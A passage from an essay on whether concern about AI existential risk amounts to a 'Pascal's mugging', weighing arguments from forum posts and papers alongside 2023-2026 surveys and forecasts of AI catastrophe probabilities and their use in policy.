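Viewers left so many questions under Miles's videos that he built a bot called Stampy to pass them to volunteers. The volunteers voted on one another's answers before the bot posted them. His team later gave the project a more formal website, AISafety.info, and announced it in *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The site includes the question from the 2019 video.

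AISafety.info's unsigned reply, *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, has the same structure as Miles's. It says that people in AI safety generally think disaster is quite plausible and maybe even probable. It adds that anyone would be astonished if the mugger were telling the truth, but much less astonished if a technology that is smarter than people, and that they aren't sure how to control, wiped them out. Surprise is a crude guide to probability, and it probably can't distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. It can distinguish 1 per cent from 10⁻²⁰, though a critic may say that she would be astonished in both cases.

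A footnote addresses that critic. If there is some good reason, X, to think that an AI catastrophe is extremely improbable, a Pascalian argument might be the only way left to justify caring about it. But the objection would then rest entirely on X, so the critic should argue for X without bringing up Pascal.

That is good advice, but it may ask too much of some critics. People refuse the mugger because he has made an extraordinary claim without supporting it, not because they have found a particular fact that rules out his powers. A critic could take the same view of AI, and her X would be that the case depends on several unproven steps. But to justify a probability like 10⁻²⁰, she would have to be almost certain that at least one step fails, and the lack of proof is not enough to make her that certain.

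### Two meanings of the phrase

Some viewers may have come to the video with a different complaint. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one person linked to it while using "Pascal's mugging" for the rhetorical move of invoking huge moral stakes to make people drastically change their priorities. Another person objected that this was extremely far from the original meaning. The second person had not watched the video but assumed it would answer that the probability of catastrophe is not trivial. They thought this answer would make viewers who had the looser meaning in mind unhappy and lead them to suspect a bait-and-switch.

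They would have a point, because someone who feels that a speaker is using the end of the world to take over her life will not be reassured to hear that it is quite likely. That only makes the demand stronger. She is objecting to how much a person can be morally required to do, and her objection would apply equally if the good result were certain. Yudkowsky had complained about this use of "Pascal's mugging" years earlier, and Miles is responding to the original meaning.

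The two people then looked for a shared definition. The first suggested being pushed into actions that are very unlikely to produce any value, because the reward would be extremely high if they did, and the second agreed. This definition concerns the chance that the action works, but the answer the second person had expected from Miles concerns the chance that the disaster happens. A person could accept that an AI catastrophe is as likely as a coin landing heads and still think that her own donation has almost no chance of preventing it.

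## Which probability matters, and can it be known? The debate from 2020 to 2026

Miles's answer left open whether one person's efforts can make a difference and whether anyone knows how likely the catastrophe is. Writers mostly discussed these questions separately.

### A pint of beer and a jet engine

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a 2021 paper by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, moves Bostrom's dialogue to a present-day pub, where a stranger with no magic powers asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The mugger hands over printouts of research on existential risk, which lead Pascal to accept that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth if humanity survives as long as the planet stays habitable. The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes the beer also makes the only vaccine, and is two pounds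 short on its electricity bill.

Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that his pint will save the vaccine, if the plague is real, at one in a million. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion, so with ten quadrillion lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal protests that humanity is 99 per cent likely to die out from something else before the billion years are up. That still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days at the mugger's rate of 20,000 days per life. The mugger mistakenly says 200 days, which understates his own case, but Pascal buys the pint anyway.

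The mugger then points out that everything Pascal does has some tiny effect on humanity's survival. If he drives to the shop near the diplomatic buildings, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched story about the other shop, but the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and any difference between them outweighs the price of groceries.

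Suppose Pascal had seen the plague on the news and was certain it was real. The pint would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of helping, and he would have only the word of a man in a pub for that, so he would probably still feel mugged.

Gregory Lewis also used the one-in-a-million figure in the forum post on small probabilities. He thought people shouldn't worry about Pascal's mugging when a risk is at least that likely. His best example was aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on at most one flight in a million. Airlines nevertheless use planes that can fly on one engine, make pilots rehearse the failure in a simulator, and have them plan for it before every take-off. Each precaution removes only part of an already tiny risk, since a pilot who skipped the training might well land safely anyway. Yet people regard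 a pilot who does the training as conscientious, not as the victim of a Pascal's mugging.

Lewis had heard people say that because they put some risk at only one in a thousand, working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. He thought this was a mistake. A smaller probability makes the work less valuable, and perhaps not worth doing, but an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can settle that. He accepted that airlines might be too careful, if the money they would save by taking less care were worth an extra crash or two a year.

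The pilot's one-in-a-million estimate rests on far more evidence than the pint's, because airlines have millions of flights to learn from. Her precautions also take far less time, since a briefing lasts a few minutes and a career in AI safety lasts decades. Lewis's example therefore makes it hard to rule out such a career just because the probability is small, but it gives little help in deciding whether to choose one.

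### God's coin

In April 2026 Elliott Thornley argued that people who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging are wrong, and so are people who respond by pointing to a high P(doom). He asked readers to imagine that everybody knows God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, and he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people.

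You say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger says it can't be, because there is a 50 per cent chance of hell, the disaster he is offering to prevent.

Nobody would hand over a wallet on hearing this, because even if hell is as likely as the stranger says, giving up the wallet would almost certainly make no difference. Thornley concluded that whether a gamble is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance of making a difference. Anyone defending work on AI safety therefore has to argue that the work has a decent chance of averting disaster, and a high P(doom) doesn't establish that.

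The argument is sound, and it exposes a gap in Miles's answer when someone uses that answer to recruit people or raise money. The size of the risk still matters because it sets an upper limit on anyone's chance of averting the disaster. Nobody can have a 5 per cent chance of averting a disaster that is only 1 per cent likely. But a person's actual chance can be far below that limit.

Thornley thought the true figure was high enough. The outcome seemed very much undecided to him, and he told readers that each of them was at most about four personal connections away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He said their chances were "way higher than 1 in a bajillion". One commenter added that American policymakers and their staff are fairly easy to meet and often already distrust large technology companies.

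This is the weakest part of the post. It is very easy for a probability to be higher than one in a bajillion, and the same four steps connect those presidents to everybody who wants the opposite policy. Another reader rightly asked Thornley for an actual estimate, and how high it would have to be to justify a whole career and not just a small precaution such as wearing a seatbelt. The post doesn't answer either question.

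### Governments, crowds and mistakes

A reader defended the usual reply, "P(doom) is high", by arguing that people normally ask what society should do. In response, Thornley narrowed his claim. He said he had mostly heard the reply given to individuals who worried that they were being mugged into working on AI safety. In that case, the reply depends on the assumption that if the risk is high, one person can probably do something about it, which he thought far too doubtful to leave unstated. If the question is whether the United States government is being mugged, the reply depends only on the assumption that the government could do something, which Thornley was happy to grant. A government can pass laws and sign treaties, so the probability of doom is close to the probability that matters for its decision.

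A second commenter wanted to defend individual action as well. He changed the story so that one person can take a huge number of separate actions, each with a tiny chance of helping, that together are certain to save far more than is lost by taking them. Someone who rejects each action because its chance is tiny will reject them all, and everyone goes to hell. Ignoring small probabilities fails here for the same reason it failed for the person who considered a century's risk one minute at a time.

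But small chances don't always add up. If Thornley's stranger is lying, handing over many wallets achieves no more than handing over one. Likewise, if no amount of research can make advanced AI safe, ten thousand researchers will all fail. Being part of a large group justifies one person's contribution only if the effort as a whole has a reasonable chance of working, which was roughly Yudkowsky's test in 2013.

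Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people, over their careers, cut the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9. On average, each person lowers the risk by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the effort has only a one-in-ten chance of achieving the cut, each person's share falls to 800 expected lives, which most people would still consider a good result for a career.

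In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) made a similar calculation for his own profession. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety, and Gowers had agreed to advise his new institute. Gowers wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. (He must mean a tenth of a percentage point, since taking 0.1 per cent off a 10 per cent risk would save only about 800,000.) Divided among a thousand mathematicians, that is 8,000 lives each, the same as in the invented example. The result depends on whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much. Gowers reported that Tsimerman himself expected something like an international treaty to do far more for safety, especially in the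 short term.

Agreeing on the number may not settle the matter either. In another forum discussion, one participant guessed that a person working on AI safety reduces the risk by about 50 in a million or less. That is 1 in 20,000, close to Wiblin's 2015 figure, and would be worth up to 400,000 lives. He still called it Pascalian to spend a career on those odds. Someone replied that people wouldn't normally say that about buying tickets in a lottery that pays out more than it takes in, even with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning. He answered that it depends on how much of his life he has to stake. He didn't mind long odds when voting, because voting takes little of it, but a career is most of what he has. This attitude to risk is coherent and fairly common, though he accepted that it would also count against spending a career on nuclear policy.

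All these sums assume that the work helps. One of Thornley's commenters pointed out that the mugger either saves everyone or does nothing, whereas work on AI safety might make a catastrophe more likely. He thought most people in the field believed some respected projects were doing so, but disagreed about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should count the chance of causing disaster as well as the chance of preventing it. In the invented example, suppose each person's work has a 60 per cent chance of doing its expected good and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm. The expected number of lives saved falls from 8,000 to 1,600. At even odds it is zero, however large the stakes. Not being able to tell whether a project helps or hurts is therefore a more serious problem than its having a small chance of helping.

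### Improbable or only speculative

Forum user JWS noticed that arguments about whether AI risk is Pascalian tend to go the same way. A sceptic calls the concern Pascalian, and the other person answers that the probability is quite large. The sceptic says the percentages come from nowhere, the other person names some eminent scientists who are worried, and the conversation deteriorates.

JWS thought the two were talking about different things. Sceptics who say "Pascalian" often object to changing laws on the basis of a subjective belief with no clear record of evidence behind it, rather than to the small probability. Pascal's wager has the same feature, since its reader is meant to act without learning anything about whether God exists. If JWS is right, persuading these sceptics will take evidence rather than a higher percentage.

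A commenter on Lewis's post had suggested building this into the definition. He imagined a statistical model of asteroids, based on long observation, that gave a new tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. He would trust the calculation and wouldn't call it Pascalian. He reserved "Pascalian" for tiny probabilities that are more or less invented and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis shared the intuition but preferred to adjust the estimate. In Lewis's view, someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish should cut the probability, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more, and then act on the lower number.

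Lewis's procedure is tidier, but it won't satisfy JWS's sceptic, who will ask where the factor of a hundred came from.

### The argument over 10 per cent

The complaint about invented numbers became much louder in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. As Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company was trying its best.

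The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public would take this for an expert estimate because of Hubinger's job. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise thought that the figure made a claim with no data behind it seem authoritative. She also restated Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how easily a P(doom) can be repeated with the wrong time period.

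The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but admitted that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, holds forecasters to account by having them predict something measurable by a set date and waiting to see what happens. Harford noted that this method doesn't work as well when the prediction is that everyone will be dead.

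Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller AI disasters, down to the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can check those predictions and may learn something about the larger risks from the results. Harford reported that these forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

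Harford also questioned what the numbers are for. He retold a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. The forecast might have been accurate, but the company had not considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, people can exchange estimates of P(doom) without discussing how a disaster might happen or how to prevent it. Harford did not say the risk was negligible, and he thought that preventing AI from killing everyone deserved serious discussion. Miles, who also dislikes arguing about the number, could agree with most of this.

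Gowers was more worried than he had been, but he wasn't sure how worried to be. Until recently he had been more concerned about climate change. He had avoided reading about extinction from AI, partly because he feared what he would be obliged to do if he believed there was a 30 per cent chance of it within five years. He came to think that his old objections were the sort people think of when they first consider the subject, and that they had well-known answers. But he said he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent.

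### What researchers and forecasters answer

Surveys are at least more representative of a profession than one alarming individual. The best-known figures still come from 2023, when Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for the probability that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Their answers varied widely. The middle 90 per cent ran from 0 to 70 per cent, so at least one researcher in twenty said zero and about as many said 70 per cent or more.

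Kauk asked 241 AI models the same question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their agreement is weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk suggests, the models presumably learned from the same published estimates.

The average answer depends greatly on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, and their average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent.

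A newer set of forecasts uses a more precise question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered once for a world in which AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and once for a world in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Their median answers were:

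| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The smallest of these forecasts, 0.08 per cent, is 1 in 1,250. A catastrophe that only just qualified would kill about 800 million people, so even this forecast implies at least 640,000 expected deaths by 2030. If the forecasts are anywhere near right, the probability of the disaster itself is not tiny in the way the mugger's is. The table also covers deaths on a scale well short of extinction, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's 10 per cent.

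Estimates are higher still for less severe outcomes. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, but "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a collapse of democratic norms.

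Some surveys avoid probabilities. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, over 4,000 researchers described in their own words what worried them most, and the centre concluded that it wasn't existential risk. A researcher could worry most about something else and still put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent, since people often worry most about harms they can already see. Tim Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, a view people can hold without having a P(doom).

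### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory of how the event would come about, or on personal judgement. They held that extinction by AI has no suitable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only judgement to rely on, and that expressing a judgement as a number makes it look more solid than it is.

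A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because records hardly test very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Probably none of them will happen. But there would be a 60 per cent chance of that even if her forecasts were correct, so her record wouldn't show that they were a hundred times too high.

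Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on someone's intuition does not count as such a reason. They preferred policies that would be worth having even if the existential risk turned out to be negligible.

The case against relying on a precise figure is convincing, since no sensible law should depend on whether P(doom) is 5 or 15 per cent. But a government that ignores the surveys still has to judge the risk, because leaving AI companies alone is also a decision, and it is a good one only if the danger is small enough or the remedy bad enough. A critic who says that nobody can estimate the risk can't also claim that it is tiny, because judgement too weak to support an estimate of 10 per cent is also too weak to support one of 10⁻²⁰. The uncertainty doesn't show that the risk is large either,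 so officials who want to impose costly restrictions will need evidence about particular systems and how they fail.

An individual choosing a career has even less evidence to use. Someone who accepted the surveys' estimates of how likely a disaster is would still have to guess how much one more person working on AI safety could reduce that probability.
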